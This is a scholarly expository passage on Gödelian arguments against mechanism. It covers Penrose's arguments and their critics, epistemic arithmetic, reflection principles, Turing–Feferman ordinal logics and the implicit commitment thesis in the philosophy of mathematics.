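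Carlson avoids the circularity by dividing knowledge into stages, which he labels with ordinals. At each stage, Ruth knows whatever follows from axioms that mention only earlier stages. These axioms can say that her knowledge at the earlier stages is true and that some program lists it, and one can verify them stage by stage. The hard part is removing the labels so that a single K remains. This works only if the stages are so similar that a sentence true with one set of labels stays true with another. Alexander (2013), in *Fast-collapsing theories*, reports that Carlson needed sophisticated results about the structure of the ordinals and transfinite induction just beyond ε₀, the ordinal that Gentzen used to prove PA consistent. Alexander proves a weaker version by elementary methods with a smaller ordinal.

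So Ruth can know that she is truthful and that she is a machine. This goes further than Benacerraf's suggestion that a person may be a machine without knowing it.

### A machine that knows its own code

One can also give up line 4 instead of line 2. Alexander (2013), in *A machine that knows its own code*, constructs a machine that knows exactly which program it is. For each number n, he writes down a set of axioms Σ(n):

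- the principles of epistemic arithmetic except factivity,
- the axioms of PA,
- the statement, for each formula, that the machine's knowledge is exactly what program n lists,
- and, for every axiom already in the set, the statement that the machine knows it.

Given n, we can mechanically construct a program that lists everything that follows from Σ(n). In general this will be some program other than n, and the third group of axioms will be false. But Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that for any mechanical way of turning programs into programs, some program lists the same things as the program it turns into. So there is an n for which program n lists exactly the consequences of Σ(n). If we choose that n and let the machine know whatever follows from Σ(n), the third group of axioms is true, and Alexander verifies the rest. Everything that follows from the axioms is therefore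 true, so the machine is factive.

The machine doesn't know that it is factive. It has its full program and can write down its Gödel sentence G without the help Lucas thought he might need, but it can't prove G. It knows that KG is equivalent to ¬G, so if it also knew KG → G, it could deduce G and contradict itself.

The failure extends beyond G. Because the machine now has its own program, it can build the self-referential sentence that Löb's proof uses, and K meets the derivability conditions. Löb's theorem therefore applies to the machine's own "I know", and the machine knows Kφ → φ only for those φ that it already knows.

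Alessandro Aldini, Vincenzo Fano and Pierluigi Graziani later extended Alexander's work with a machine that knows its own code and, in at least one specific case, knows that it is sound. Reinhardt's argument shows that such a machine still cannot know factivity in general if the other principles of epistemic arithmetic are kept.

### The exchange between the two kinds of knowledge

A truthful machine that satisfies the rest of epistemic arithmetic can know that everything it knows is true, and even that it is some machine, but then it doesn't know which one. It can instead know exactly which machine it is, but then it doesn't know that everything it knows is true. Either way, it doesn't know, of the specific program that produces its knowledge, that this program lists only truths. According to Hao Wang's record, Gödel had seen that if some computer is equivalent to mathematical intuition,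 either we don't know its exact specification or we don't know that it works correctly.

The restriction applies to what a machine knows about itself, and another machine can know more about it. In his dissertation, Alexander studied groups of machines with a ranking that has no infinite descending chains. In some of these groups, every machine knows the exact code of every member, including its own, and knows that all the machines ranked below it are truthful. A higher machine can then prove the Gödel sentence of a lower one. Lucas had this kind of help in mind, but it is no evidence that any member of the group is more than a machine. If the ranking allows an infinite descent, as it does when two machines are each ranked below the other, no such group exists, provided the machines know some basic facts about computable ordinals.

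### What the models leave out

Ruth never makes a mistake, and she knows every logical truth, even though most logical truths, as Koellner observes, contain more symbols than there are fundamental particles in the observable universe. The trade-off is proved for Ruth, but a real person might fail to know her program, or fail to know that she is truthful, for reasons unrelated to Gödel's theorems.

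In these models, a machine is also only a list of sentences about numbers and about its own knowledge. Alexander writes at the start of his 2011 paper that it isn't about artificial intelligence or conscious machines. Different programs can produce the same list, and the models don't describe how a program arrives at a sentence or what it would be like to recognise the program as one's own. They also can't include the inductive evidence that Shapiro mentions, or facts about a program's origin, which Penrose thinks people could know even if they couldn't follow the program itself.

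The list of what the machine knows is also fixed. Alexander notes that a computer can produce this list at least as long as nobody disturbs the machine from outside, but people are constantly disturbed. Suppose a scientist examines Ruth's brain, works out that her program is e, and tells her. If she learns this from him, her list has changed, and e may describe only what she would have proved if he hadn't told her. If e does account for his visit, and she comes to know that it does, she can no longer know that everything she knows is true. But a sensible person would probably believe him while allowing some chance that he is wrong, and epistemic arithmetic has no way to express that.

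## Penrose's later argument and the attempts to make it precise

In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), the mathematician and physicist Roger Penrose concluded that human mathematicians do not use "a knowably sound algorithm" to find out what is true. A mechanist can accept this. Benacerraf had said much the same about Ruth, who may be a machine as long as she can't prove that her program lists only truths. In *Minds, Machines, And Mathematics* (1995), Chalmers rejects Penrose's case against mechanism but thinks Penrose's conclusion about algorithms is correct.

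Penrose also wanted to show that no algorithm, known or unknown, matches what mathematicians can understand. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he inferred that consciousness must arise from quantum processes, and that explaining it scientifically might require a revolution in physics.

### The ways out for a mechanist

In a reply to nine reviewers of the book, Penrose (1996) lists what a mechanist could still say. Mathematical understanding might be unsound. It might follow an algorithm that nobody can know. Or people might be able to know the algorithm without knowing what role it plays in their thinking, or that it yields only truths. He accepts that these are logically possible but finds none of them plausible.

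Penrose agrees that individual mathematicians often make mistakes. His claim is about what they can establish in principle, and he thinks they can correct their errors because they can recognise the standard those errors fall short of. He says that if mathematical reasoning were unsound even in principle, all of science would collapse with it. That overstates the danger. Feferman (1995) reports in *Penrose's Gödelian Argument* that a system reducible to PA appears to cover all the mathematics that science uses, so physics could survive a hidden falsehood in higher set theory.

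Chalmers doesn't appeal to people's unsoundness either, but for a better reason. If that were the only thing wrong with Penrose's argument, no sound system could match people's competence in arithmetic, and people would need their flaws to see that Gödel sentences are true. He finds this implausible.

The more natural position is that people's reasoning follows a sound algorithm that they can't recognise as sound. Gödel had allowed for this, and in a remark Krajewski quotes, he added that people might even discover a machine that follows such an algorithm empirically. Penrose calls the position far-fetched and gives two reasons.

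One is that people could check the algorithm piece by piece. If it consists of axioms and rules, they would find each axiom evident and each rule valid, since they could hardly have been relying on rules they find dubious. They could then see that the whole system is sound. Chalmers replies that a program simulating a brain would instead process a statement and eventually output "yes" or "no". A theorem of William Craig's guarantees that some set of axioms and rules yields the same results, but those rules may be as complicated as the original program, and nobody could tell by inspection whether they preserve truth.

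Penrose's other reason is evolutionary. The algorithm would have to answer questions that go far beyond ZFC, such as whether ZFC is consistent, and these made no difference to our remote ancestors' survival. He thinks natural selection could have favoured a general capacity to understand, but only if that capacity isn't an algorithm. This condition is unnecessary, because a general capacity that helped people plan and argue, and that their descendants later applied to set theory, could have evolved whether or not it is computational.

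### A robot whose training is known

One objection is that the algorithm may be too complicated for anyone to know. Penrose answers that people could still know how it came about. He imagines researchers using neural networks, genetic algorithms, random inputs and a simulated environment to train a robot to do mathematics. The robot's final wiring may be unimaginably complicated, but the researchers know the procedures that produced it. He says there would be no point in trying to do artificial intelligence if its procedures were unknowable.

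A computer could then simulate the whole process and collect the statements that robots of this kind mark as established beyond doubt. One could use these statements to construct a formal system F for the robots' mathematics without understanding how any robot thinks. The book presents this argument as a dialogue between a human, Albert Imperator, and his robot. Moravec (1995), in *Roger Penrose's Gravitonic Brains*, says the dialogue summarises the two hundred pages around it. At the end the robot goes mad, having concluded that God must have planted a divine algorithm in it through the chance elements in its construction.

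Robots would make mistakes too, so Penrose restricts the argument to a finite set of their statements. He claims that only something like a "conspiracy" could defeat every computational procedure for weeding out the errors. But for any finite set of statements, some program lists exactly the true ones. The difficulty is knowing which program that is, and the robots might not know even without a conspiracy.

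The reply about training is a good answer to the objection that the program is too complex, but it doesn't give the robot any reason to think that F is sound. Alexander's machine knows its own complete code and still can't prove its own Gödel sentence. Chalmers adds that people who learned their program by examining their brains would be using information from outside the program, and Gödel's theorem doesn't limit what they can learn that way.

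### The new argument

Penrose gives another argument in sections 3.16 and 3.23 of the book, which doesn't require anyone to inspect F and find it sound. He complains that only one of his nine reviewers, Chalmers, discussed it. The argument isn't his own main reason for rejecting mechanism, since he says Gödel's theorem alone persuaded him when he heard about it in a logic course at Cambridge in 1952 or 1953.

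Let F be any formal system, and let "I am F" be short for "F captures every method of mathematical proof that people could use". Ruth, the idealised mathematician, reasons as follows.

1. Suppose that I am F.
2. What I can prove is true, so F is sound.
3. Let F′ be the system that consists of F with "I am F" as an extra axiom. By supposition the new axiom is true, so F′ is sound too.
4. F′ is therefore consistent. So its Gödel sentence, G(F′), is true, and F′ doesn't prove it.
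5. I have now proved, without knowing whether I am F, that if I am F, then G(F′). If I am F, then F proves this conditional as well.
6. F′ contains F and the axiom "I am F", so F′ proves G(F′). This contradicts step 4.
7. So I am not F. The same reasoning applies to every other system.

Putnam had objected that Lucas needs to know that the machine is consistent. In Penrose's later argument, the consistency of F′ follows from the supposition and Ruth's trust in her own proofs. Benacerraf had pointed out that Ruth might be a machine without knowing which one, and she doesn't claim to know which one she is. Chalmers found none of the obvious flaws of Lucas's argument in Penrose's, although he admits he feels that it reaches its conclusion "as if by magic".

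Chalmers states the supposition as "I know that I am F". With that supposition, the argument would show only that Ruth can't discover that she is F, which is close to what Reinhardt proved in epistemic arithmetic. Penrose insists that "I am F" is enough, and that Ruth therefore can't be F whether or not she believes it. But Reinhardt also proved that mechanism is consistent with epistemic arithmetic, where Ruth knows Kφ → φ for every φ. If Penrose is right, his argument must use something that epistemic arithmetic lacks.

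### Chalmers on believing oneself consistent

Chalmers thinks the contradiction in step 6 does not depend on Ruth being a machine. Let B(φ) mean that Ruth believes φ "unassailably", Penrose's word for "beyond doubt". Chalmers assumes that Ruth's beliefs obey the derivability conditions P1–P3, with B in place of □, and that she can also assert her own consistency, ¬B(0 = 1). Let G be a sentence equivalent to ¬B(G). The proof of the second incompleteness theorem then applies to her beliefs, so her certainty that she is consistent commits her to G, and therefore to a contradiction.

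This proof, which the reviewer Daryl McCullough suggested to Chalmers, doesn't assume that a program lists Ruth's beliefs. Chalmers concludes that the contradiction should make Ruth give up her certainty that she is sound rather than, as Penrose argued, the supposition that she is F. He writes that people may be sound but cannot know it unassailably.

That is more than the proof establishes. Carlson's truthful machine, which doesn't know its own program, is consistent even though its list includes "I don't know that 0 = 1". It avoids the contradiction because "know" is an operator in its language, so it can't form the sentence G about its own knowledge. Chalmers's result applies to reasoners who can form G and whose beliefs obey P1–P3 without exception.

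### Penrose's restriction to P-sentences

Penrose replies that it would be strange if mathematicians couldn't trust their own methods of proof, since the point of a proof is to make people believe its conclusion. But he agrees that unrestricted self-trust leads to paradox, as unrestricted talk about the set of all sets does. To avoid this, he limits the trust to what he calls P-sentences, which state that a particular computation never halts. Con(S) is equivalent to a P-sentence, and so is the Gödel sentence of any formal system.

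To show that self-trust of this kind is consistent, he describes a reasoner that outputs exactly the true P-sentences. No computer could do this, but that doesn't matter for the example. The reasoner may privately think that all its outputs are true. The sentence "I never output this sentence" leads to no contradiction, because it isn't a P-sentence, so the reasoner isn't allowed to output it.

This reply depends on a distinction that Feferman had accused Penrose of blurring. Sometimes Penrose called a system sound if every P-sentence it proves is true, which for systems containing PA is equivalent to consistency. Elsewhere he meant that everything it proves is true, which is much stronger. He had also treated the statement that a system is omega-consistent as a P-sentence, but its logical form is more complicated. He had also said that a consistent system always stays consistent when its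 Gödel sentence is added, which is false for PA with the added axiom ¬Con(PA). Feferman thought these errors "should give one pause" but didn't by themselves undermine Penrose's case. Penrose accepted the corrections and replaced omega-consistency with the Gödel sentence in later printings.

Feferman agreed with Penrose that mathematicians don't find proofs by searching mechanically through all of them, and he thought a computational model of the mind extremely implausible. His more basic complaint was that the Gödelian argument did nothing to strengthen this opinion.

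### The argument in symbols

Whether the restriction to P-sentences works depends on which sentences the argument applies Ruth's self-trust to. Let K and F be predicates, where K(φ) means that Ruth can prove φ and F(φ) means that F proves φ. Let M be the sentence "for every sentence x, F(x) if and only if K(x)", which expresses "I am F" and has no counterpart in epistemic arithmetic.

F′ proves a sentence φ exactly when F proves M → φ. So the Gödel sentence of F′, G, is true if and only if F doesn't prove M → G. The following derivation condenses one by Stern, who notes that Stewart Shapiro published a very similar one in 2003.

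1. G ↔ ¬F(M → G), by the fixed-point lemma.
2. K(M → G) → (M → G), by factivity.
3. M → G. Suppose that M is true and G is false. By line 1, F proves M → G, and by M, Ruth can prove it too. By line 2, M → G is then true, so G is true after all.
4. K(M → G), from line 3 by necessitation, since Ruth has just proved it.
5. M → F(M → G), from line 4, because if M is true, F proves whatever Ruth can prove.
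6. M → ¬G, from lines 1 and 5.
7. ¬M, from lines 3 and 6.

Every step is valid, and the only assumptions about Ruth are factivity and necessitation. But Montague's theorem shows that these two principles are inconsistent when they hold for all sentences. Ruth could just as well use them to prove M, the statement that she is F.

Lines 2 and 4 apply the principles to M → G, which isn't a P-sentence, or even a sentence of arithmetic, because M mentions K. If Ruth's self-trust covers only P-sentences, both lines lose their justification. Stern makes the same point about limiting the principles to arithmetic. Penrose's restriction therefore avoids the paradox but also rules out two steps he needs.

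He could extend the self-trust to conditionals of the form "if I am F, then P", where P is a P-sentence. The principles are then consistent, because if no program lists what Ruth can prove, every such conditional is trivially true and she can know them all. The derivation also works, so she isn't a machine. But a mechanist has no reason to accept the extension. If Ruth is F, then M is true, and M → G is equivalent to the statement that she can't prove M → G. This makes M → G a version of the knower sentence for her, so any reason for exempting the knower sentence from factivity or necessitation also applies to M → G.

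Shapiro had reached a similar verdict. He argued that Penrose seems to need unrestricted notions of truth and of what people can know, which makes his premises inconsistent. In his view, the usual restrictions on these notions either break the argument or assume something that a mechanist can reject. Anderson's levels of knowledge are one such restriction. If M is about what Ruth knows₀, line 4 gives her only knowledge₁ of M → G, and line 5 no longer follows. The logician Per Lindström, who analysed the argument in 2001, wrote in 2006 that people generally agree it is inconclusive but that it is less clear exactly why.

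Stern also considers a version that replaces necessitation with P1 for F, so that F proves whatever Ruth derives. Line 5 then follows without line 4, and the premises are consistent. But Ruth is now reasoning in F and knows that she is. The conclusion is only that she can't both be F and know which system she is, which is the weaker result Penrose wanted to improve on.

### Adding a truth predicate

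Another possibility is that the paradox comes from truth and not from provability. The argument might then work once someone supplies a consistent theory of truth. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, finds that it requires notions of truth and absolute provability that apply to sentences containing those same notions. He reconstructs it, as Stern reports, from three principles:

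- Everything that Ruth can prove is true.
- If φ, then "φ" is true.
- If the theory proves φ, it also proves that Ruth can prove φ.

Stern found two gaps in this reconstruction. F′ contains everything that follows from F together with "I am F", so to show that F′ is sound, one has to assume that whatever follows by modus ponens from true sentences is true. And to get from "G(F′) is true" to G(F′), one has to assume that truth works normally for arithmetical sentences. With these additions the argument is valid, but the principles about truth are inconsistent even without any assumptions about Ruth.

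The liar sentence λ, which is equivalent to "λ is not true", shows why. If λ weren't true, then λ would hold, and by the second principle it would be true. So λ is true. But then ¬λ holds, so ¬λ is true as well. By modus ponens, 0 = 1 is true, and since truth works normally for arithmetic, 0 = 1. Stern also shows that if either of the two additions is dropped, the remaining principles don't imply that Ruth isn't a machine.

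He then tries limiting the principles to sentences that don't contain the word "true". This blocks the liar paradox, but a sentence equivalent to "Ruth can't prove this sentence" still leads to a contradiction. He concludes that the argument is incoherent because it relies on a naive notion of truth or of provability.

Koellner instead fixes one theory of truth, due to Feferman, that distinguishes determinate sentences from indeterminate ones such as the liar. His system DTK adds absolute provability to this theory. In DTK, Gödel's disjunction is provable and Penrose's argument is invalid. But DTK neither proves nor refutes either disjunct, that the mind surpasses every machine or that there are absolutely undecidable sentences. Both remain undecided when Koellner strengthens the principles about provability, and he gives reasons to think that no plausible change to the theory of truth would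 settle them.

The argument fails in DTK at two steps. When Ruth judges that F′ is sound, she moves from "I am F" to "it is true that I am F". She also moves from having derived "if I am F, then G(F′)" to being able to prove it. Koellner holds that the sentence she starts from in each step is indeterminate, so neither step is legitimate. *Analysis of Penrose's Second Argument Formalised in DTK System* (Corradini and Galvan 2022) replies that both steps become legitimate if one interprets these sentences as being only about arithmetical formulas. It still finds the argument partly inconclusive under that interpretation.

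### A theory in which the strategy works

Penrose's general strategy is to suppose that Ruth is some formal system and derive a contradiction. Stern found a consistent theory in which this succeeds. The theory combines KFC, the descendant of Kripke's theory of truth that he also uses for the knower paradox, with the principle that everything Ruth can prove is true. In KFC, if "φ" is true, then φ, and if "φ or ψ" is true, then "φ" is true or "ψ" is true.

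1. Suppose that a system F, which uses ordinary logic, proves exactly what Ruth can prove.
2. F proves "λ or not λ", where λ is the liar sentence, because every sentence of this form is a theorem of ordinary logic.
3. So Ruth can prove "λ or not λ", and it is true.
4. So either "λ" is true or "not λ" is true.
5. If "λ" is true, then not λ, because λ is equivalent to "λ is not true". If "not λ" is true, then again not λ. So not λ.
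6. But not λ is equivalent to "λ is true", from which λ follows. This is a contradiction, so Ruth isn't F.

The proof doesn't use Gödel's theorems or depend on what F's program is. But it relies on a feature of KFC that Stern calls pathological. KFC proves "λ or not λ" and also proves that "λ or not λ" isn't true. By KFC's own standard, then, every system that uses ordinary logic is unsound, whereas participants in the debate about minds and machines assumed that good mathematical systems prove only truths.

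The conclusion is also not the one Penrose wanted. Ruth differs from F because F proves an elementary logical truth that she can't prove, so the difference, if anything, favors the machine. The argument also doesn't exclude a program that lists sentences without following ordinary logic. In his companion paper, Stern explicitly assumes that every candidate system includes ordinary logic, and notes that Koellner's more general definition of mechanism doesn't require this.

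The philosopher Tim Maudlin defends a theory of this kind and holds that people may properly assert some sentences that aren't true, including the theory's own consequences. Someone who agrees with him could assert that the mind is not a machine, but KFC can't prove that this assertion is true.

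## Accepting a theory and accepting that it is sound

Penrose has Ruth say that everything she can prove is true. Mathematicians make a narrower claim of the same kind when they say that everything PA proves is true. Someone who accepts PA normally also accepts that it is consistent and that it proves only truths, although PA proves neither. It would be strange to assert whatever follows from PA's axioms but decline to say whether 0 = 1 follows from them. Many logicians conclude that accepting PA commits a person to its soundness.

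We can see this commitment in how she would treat a proof she can't see. Suppose a reliable colleague tells her that φ has a proof in PA but he has lost it. If she accepts PA, she will accept φ. She was willing to do this before he told her anything, so she already accepted □φ → φ, including for sentences φ that PA doesn't prove. By Löb's theorem, PA doesn't prove □φ → φ for those sentences.

### Local, uniform and global reflection

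There are three standard ways to express the soundness of PA. In each of them, □ means provability in PA.

- **Local reflection** is the family of sentences □φ → φ that PA⁺ adds to PA.
- **Uniform reflection** has one sentence for each formula φ(x) with a free variable: ∀x (□φ(x) → φ(x)). It says that for every number x, if PA proves that φ holds of x, then φ holds of x.
- **Global reflection** is the single sentence "every theorem of PA is true". It requires a truth predicate, which PA lacks, and the usual clauses for it, such as "a conjunction is true if and only if both its parts are true".

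Each principle is stronger than the one before, and local reflection is stronger than Con(PA). Each example below is unprovable from the principle in the previous row.

| Added to PA | Something it proves |
|---|---|
| Con(PA) | PA doesn't prove 0 = 1 |
| Local reflection | PA + Con(PA) is consistent |
| Uniform reflection | Goodstein's theorem |
| Global reflection, with the clauses for truth | PA with uniform reflection added is consistent |

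The argument for the second row uses this instance of local reflection: if PA proves ¬Con(PA), then ¬Con(PA) holds. Local reflection also implies Con(PA), so PA doesn't prove ¬Con(PA), which means that PA + Con(PA) is consistent. By the second incompleteness theorem, PA + Con(PA) can't prove its own consistency.

For the third row, PA can prove that, for every x, PA proves that the Goodstein sequence starting from x reaches zero. PA can't prove that every such sequence reaches zero, but this follows once uniform reflection is added.

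Adding local reflection to PA isn't enough to prove Goodstein's theorem. If PA proves φ, it also proves □φ → φ. If PA doesn't prove φ, then □φ → φ follows from the true sentence "no number codes a proof of φ". So everything local reflection proves follows from PA together with true sentences of the form "every number has this checkable property", and even all the true sentences of that form, added to PA, don't prove Goodstein's theorem.

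A mathematician explaining why PA is sound would probably argue for global reflection by induction on the length of proofs. The axioms are true and the rules of inference preserve truth, so every theorem is true. PA can't carry out this induction because it can't express the property of being true.

### Repeating the step

Let PA₁ be PA with uniform reflection for PA, let PA₂ be PA₁ with uniform reflection for PA₁, and so on. PA_ω is the union of the finite stages, and PA_{ω+1} adds uniform reflection for PA_ω. Turing (1939) was the first to describe sequences of this kind. He continued them through the infinite ordinals and called them ordinal logics.

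If one stage is sound, so is the next, and a stage that only collects earlier sound stages is sound too. Consistency doesn't always carry over, as the example of PA with the false axiom ¬Con(PA) showed. Wrigley (2019), in *Axiomatization and Incompleteness in Arithmetic and Set Theory*, therefore argues that anyone who thinks the mind can always go beyond a given machine should describe the mind as adding reflection, not the Gödel sentences Lucas used.

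Turing proved that every true sentence of the form "every number has this checkable property" is provable at a stage ω + 1. These sentences include Con(S) for every consistent system S, and Goldbach's conjecture and the Riemann hypothesis if they are true. He hoped to do the same for sentences of the form "for every number there is another such that …", which include Goodstein's theorem. Feferman showed in 1962 that adding consistency statements or local reflection does not achieve this, however long one continues. But he proved that with uniform reflection, every true sentence of arithmetic is provable at some stage.

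Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger (2024), in *Feferman's completeness theorem*, worked out how many stages this takes. For a true sentence that begins "for every x there is a y such that for every z", ω + 1 stages are enough. With five alternating quantifiers instead of three, ω² + 1 are enough, where ω² is ω copies of ω placed end to end. The pattern continues, and in general fewer stages are not enough.

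So it seems that anyone who trusts PA, and keeps trusting the results of that trust, could settle every question in arithmetic. This would support Gödel's belief that no mathematical problem is absolutely unsolvable.

### How the notation can hide the answer

The result depends on how one describes the theories. To add reflection for a theory, one has to write "provable in this theory" as a formula of arithmetic. This requires a program that lists the theory's axioms, and different programs can list the same axioms.

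A program could print the axioms of PA and, after each one, check whether the next even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, printing 0 = 1 if it is not. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, this program prints exactly the axioms of PA. PA proves that if the printed sentences are consistent, then Goldbach's conjecture is true, because a counterexample would make the program print 0 = 1. So if the conjecture is true, PA plus "PA is consistent" proves it, as long as we describe PA as the sentences this program prints. Nobody could learn from this that the conjecture is true, because to know that the program prints only the axioms of PA, they would already have to know that there is no counterexample.

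Turing fixed the descriptions of PA and the finite stages in advance, so he couldn't use this trick there. But an infinite stage requires a new choice of description. Feferman used Stephen Kleene's system of names for ordinals, in which 0 names 0, and if n names an ordinal, 2ⁿ names the next one. If program e lists names for an increasing sequence of ordinals, 3·5ᵉ names their limit. Infinitely many programs list names for 0, 1, 2 and so on in order, so ω has infinitely many names. *Ordinal logics* (Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1998) accordingly defines an ordinal logic as a uniform way to assign a formal system to each *representation* of an ordinal.

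In a modern version of Turing's proof, program e lists the finite ordinals while testing a sentence φ of the form "every number has this checkable property". If it finds a counterexample, it switches to the name of the stage *after* 3·5ᵉ. The theory named 3·5ᵉ would then contain reflection for itself and would be inconsistent for the same reason as T. This argument can be carried out in PA, so PA proves that if the theory named 3·5ᵉ is consistent, φ is true. The next stage proves that this theory is consistent, and therefore proves φ. If φ is true, 3·5ᵉ is a genuine name for ω and the next stage is ω + 1; otherwise, 3·5ᵉ names no ordinal.

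Turing saw this difficulty. According to Wrigley, he remarked that if Fermat's last theorem was true, one could prove it this way, but that one would really be assuming the theorem in taking a certain number to name an ordinal.

In their first proof of Feferman's theorem, Pakhomov and colleagues turn any arithmetical sentence φ into a program that arranges numbers in an order, which has no infinite descending sequence exactly when φ is true. Repeating uniform reflection along this order produces theories that can prove φ. But these theories are trustworthy only if the order has no infinite descending sequence, so here too a person has to know that φ is true before she can rely on the proof.

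### Why there is no general method

No single name works for every φ, because each name gives a theory whose theorems a computer can list, and by Gödel's theorem that theory leaves out some truths. Recognising genuine names as they come up is hard too. Wrigley cites a theorem of Torkel Franzén's that there is a computable way to turn each arithmetical sentence into a number that names an ordinal if and only if the sentence is true. Anyone who could recognise all the names could therefore recognise every truth of arithmetic.

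Feferman and Clifford Spector proved in 1962 that even if one continues through every ordinal that has a name, choosing the names in a single increasing sequence, one can still miss some true sentences of Turing's simple form. Other sequences of names yield every truth, but *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) points out that identifying one of these is harder than identifying the truths of arithmetic directly.

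Ruth could be more careful and move to a new stage only after she has proved, at a stage she has already reached, that its name is genuine. Feferman called such progressions autonomous. She now has a reason for every step, but a computer can list everything she will prove this way, so she again misses some truths.

Lucas would have to check the name of the mechanist's system before he could trust the next theory, even though he only has to go one step further and the next name is easy to compute. This is because, as Wrigley points out, a mechanist can propose a machine without knowing whether its theory belongs to the progression at all. Gödel thought that people have a non-mechanical way to define well-orderings, which are orders without infinite descent, but Wrigley finds no argument for this in the passage Lucas cites.

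Wrigley concludes that repeated reflection can't explain how a mind could prove every arithmetical truth, since the mind would need to know some of those truths beforehand. This is convincing for ordinal notations like Turing's. But people do recognise some well-orderings, such as that of ε₀, the ordinal in Gentzen's consistency proof for PA, by thinking about the order itself. Pakhomov and colleagues note that for natural notations of this sort, the number of stages a theory needs does measure its strength. Still, these examples don't give anyone a general method for recognising well-orderings.

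### The implicit commitment thesis

So far the question has been how far a person could get by repeating the step from accepting a theory to accepting that it is sound. It is also controversial whether she has to take the first step. According to the implicit commitment thesis, anyone who accepts a mathematical theory S is committed to some statements that S doesn't prove, such as Con(S) or reflection for S. She may never have thought about these statements, but she couldn't reasonably reject them while still accepting S. *Reflecting on believability* calls the justification of this step one of the fundamental problems in the epistemology of mathematics.

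In 2015 the philosopher Walter Dean objected that some people have coherent reasons for accepting a theory and nothing beyond it. He gave two examples:

- William Tait's finitist accepts primitive recursive arithmetic, a system weaker than PA, because each of its theorems follows from the idea of a finite sequence. The general notion of a proof in that system is not one that she has.
- Daniel Isaacson holds that PA contains exactly the arithmetical truths that people can see from their grasp of the natural numbers alone. Con(PA) is also about numbers, but to see that it is true one has to use concepts from outside arithmetic.

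Ethan Brauer argues in *In defense of the implicit commitment thesis* that the finitist never accepts primitive recursive arithmetic under a description she can recognise, so the thesis doesn't apply to her. He concedes that Isaacson's view is a counterexample to the fully general thesis, but he thinks a slightly weaker version is enough to explain how people like us come to accept reflection. He argues for the thesis from mathematical certainty. This seems a promising place to start, because someone who is certain of PA's axioms can hardly think they might contradict each other, while someone who adopts PA only as a working hypothesis can wait to see whether it is consistent.

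In *The Implicit Commitment of Arithmetical Theories and Its Semantic Core*, Carlo Nicolai and Mario Piazza try to reconcile the thesis with Dean's examples. They also consider Edward Nelson, who doubted even that exponentiation always yields a number and accepted only very weak systems of arithmetic. On their account, everyone who accepts S is committed to a fixed core that includes the claim that the axioms of S are true. Whether they are also committed to reflection depends on why they accept S.

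For PA, this core proves no new sentences of arithmetic. Getting from "all the axioms are true" to "all the theorems are true" requires applying induction to truth, and Isaacson can decline that step. This compromise is attractive, but it means that accepting PA doesn't by itself commit a person to Con(PA).

*Implicit Commitment in a General Setting* (2023) discusses a formal theory in which two assumptions support a stronger conclusion. Roughly, the first is that a person who accepts a theory is committed to the truth of its axioms. The second is that two sets of axioms carry the same commitments if a weak arithmetic can prove that they have the same consequences. PA can be rewritten so that all its theorems count as axioms. By the first assumption, anyone who accepts the rewritten theory is committed to the truth of all those theorems. By the second, so is anyone who accepts PA, and this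 gives uniform reflection. But Isaacson could reject the second assumption, because whether a person can see that an axiom is true may depend on how it is presented to her.

Cezary Cieślinski derives reflection from what it is reasonable to believe. In his system, the theorems of PA are believable, and so is anything that follows by modus ponens from believable sentences. If each of φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on is believable, then so is "for every x, φ(x)". Take any sentence φ and any number n:

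1. If n codes a proof of φ, then φ is a theorem and therefore believable. So "if n codes a proof of φ, then φ" is believable as well.
2. If n doesn't code a proof of φ, PA proves that it doesn't. The same conditional is again believable.
3. The conditional is therefore believable for every n, and so is the generalisation, which is equivalent to □φ → φ.

Cieślinski doesn't assume that everything believable is true, so he avoids Montague's paradox. His argument depends mainly on the last step, which goes from infinitely many separate beliefs to a general one. A person who accepts PA only one theorem at a time might not accept that step.

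### Entitlement without proof

Perhaps a person can reasonably trust PA without an argument for its soundness. The philosopher Crispin Wright observed that every inquiry takes some things for granted. A scientist who reads a thermometer presupposes that her eyes are working, and if she checked them, she would have to rely on something else. Wright holds that we are *entitled* to trust such presuppositions if we have no particular reason to doubt them and any attempt to justify them would rest on others that are no more secure.

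The consistency of PA looks like a presupposition of this kind for anyone who uses PA to find out about numbers. Leon Horsten has argued that reflecting on one's acceptance of a theory leads naturally to accepting its consistency. With Martin Fischer and Nicolai, he used Wright's idea to argue that a person can be entitled to rely on a notion of truth that makes φ and "φ is true" interchangeable, and that this can help to justify stronger mathematical principles. A person who relies on this notion has to give up classical logic when she reasons about truth, as she does in Jerzak's solution to the knower paradox.

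Entitlement explains how someone could trust PA without a proof of Con(PA), and Löb's theorem doesn't forbid that. But entitlement doesn't guarantee that she is right. Mathematicians who assumed that every property determines a set had no particular reason to doubt it until someone found the contradiction. If they were entitled to their assumption, people can be entitled to trust an inconsistent theory. Whether PA deserves more confidence than that assumption did depends on the evidence for PA's consistency.

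*The Limits of Arithmetical Pluralism* (2026) cites Horsten's account and the implicit commitment thesis among several reasons for extending PA with Con(PA). If the thesis is true, someone who instead accepts PA with ¬Con(PA) is committed to the consistency of her theory, which implies Con(PA). She is therefore committed to a contradiction even though her theory is consistent. A critic might take this as a reason to reject the thesis, while a defender can answer that her theory was false to begin with.

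Michael Dummett held that no fixed list of axioms captures the concept of a natural number, but that people understand a general principle for extending any such list. *On the Concept of Arithmetic Consequence* (2026) identifies this principle with reflection. It treats the laws of arithmetic as constituting their subject matter, so accepting them isn't a guess about independently existing numbers. That would explain why someone who accepts the laws doesn't then wonder whether they are true. She can still ask whether they are consistent, since contradictory laws wouldn't describe anything.

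### Feferman's open-ended schemes

Feferman thought that the usual notion of a formal system misrepresents what mathematicians accept. Nobody learns induction as PA's infinite collection of axioms about addition and multiplication. In *Gödel's incompleteness theorems, free will and mathematical thought*, he proposes that people accept it as a single open-ended scheme, which covers any property mathematicians may come to understand later, in whatever vocabulary they then use.

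This suggests why accepting PA seems to bring its soundness with it. Once a person understands "true sentence of arithmetic", her acceptance of induction already covers the property of being true, so she can conclude by induction on the length of proofs that every theorem of PA is true. Feferman developed this idea over decades. Nicolai and Piazza describe how he moved from long progressions of theories to a more compact "reflective closure", in which a truth predicate makes explicit what a person accepts in accepting the original theory.

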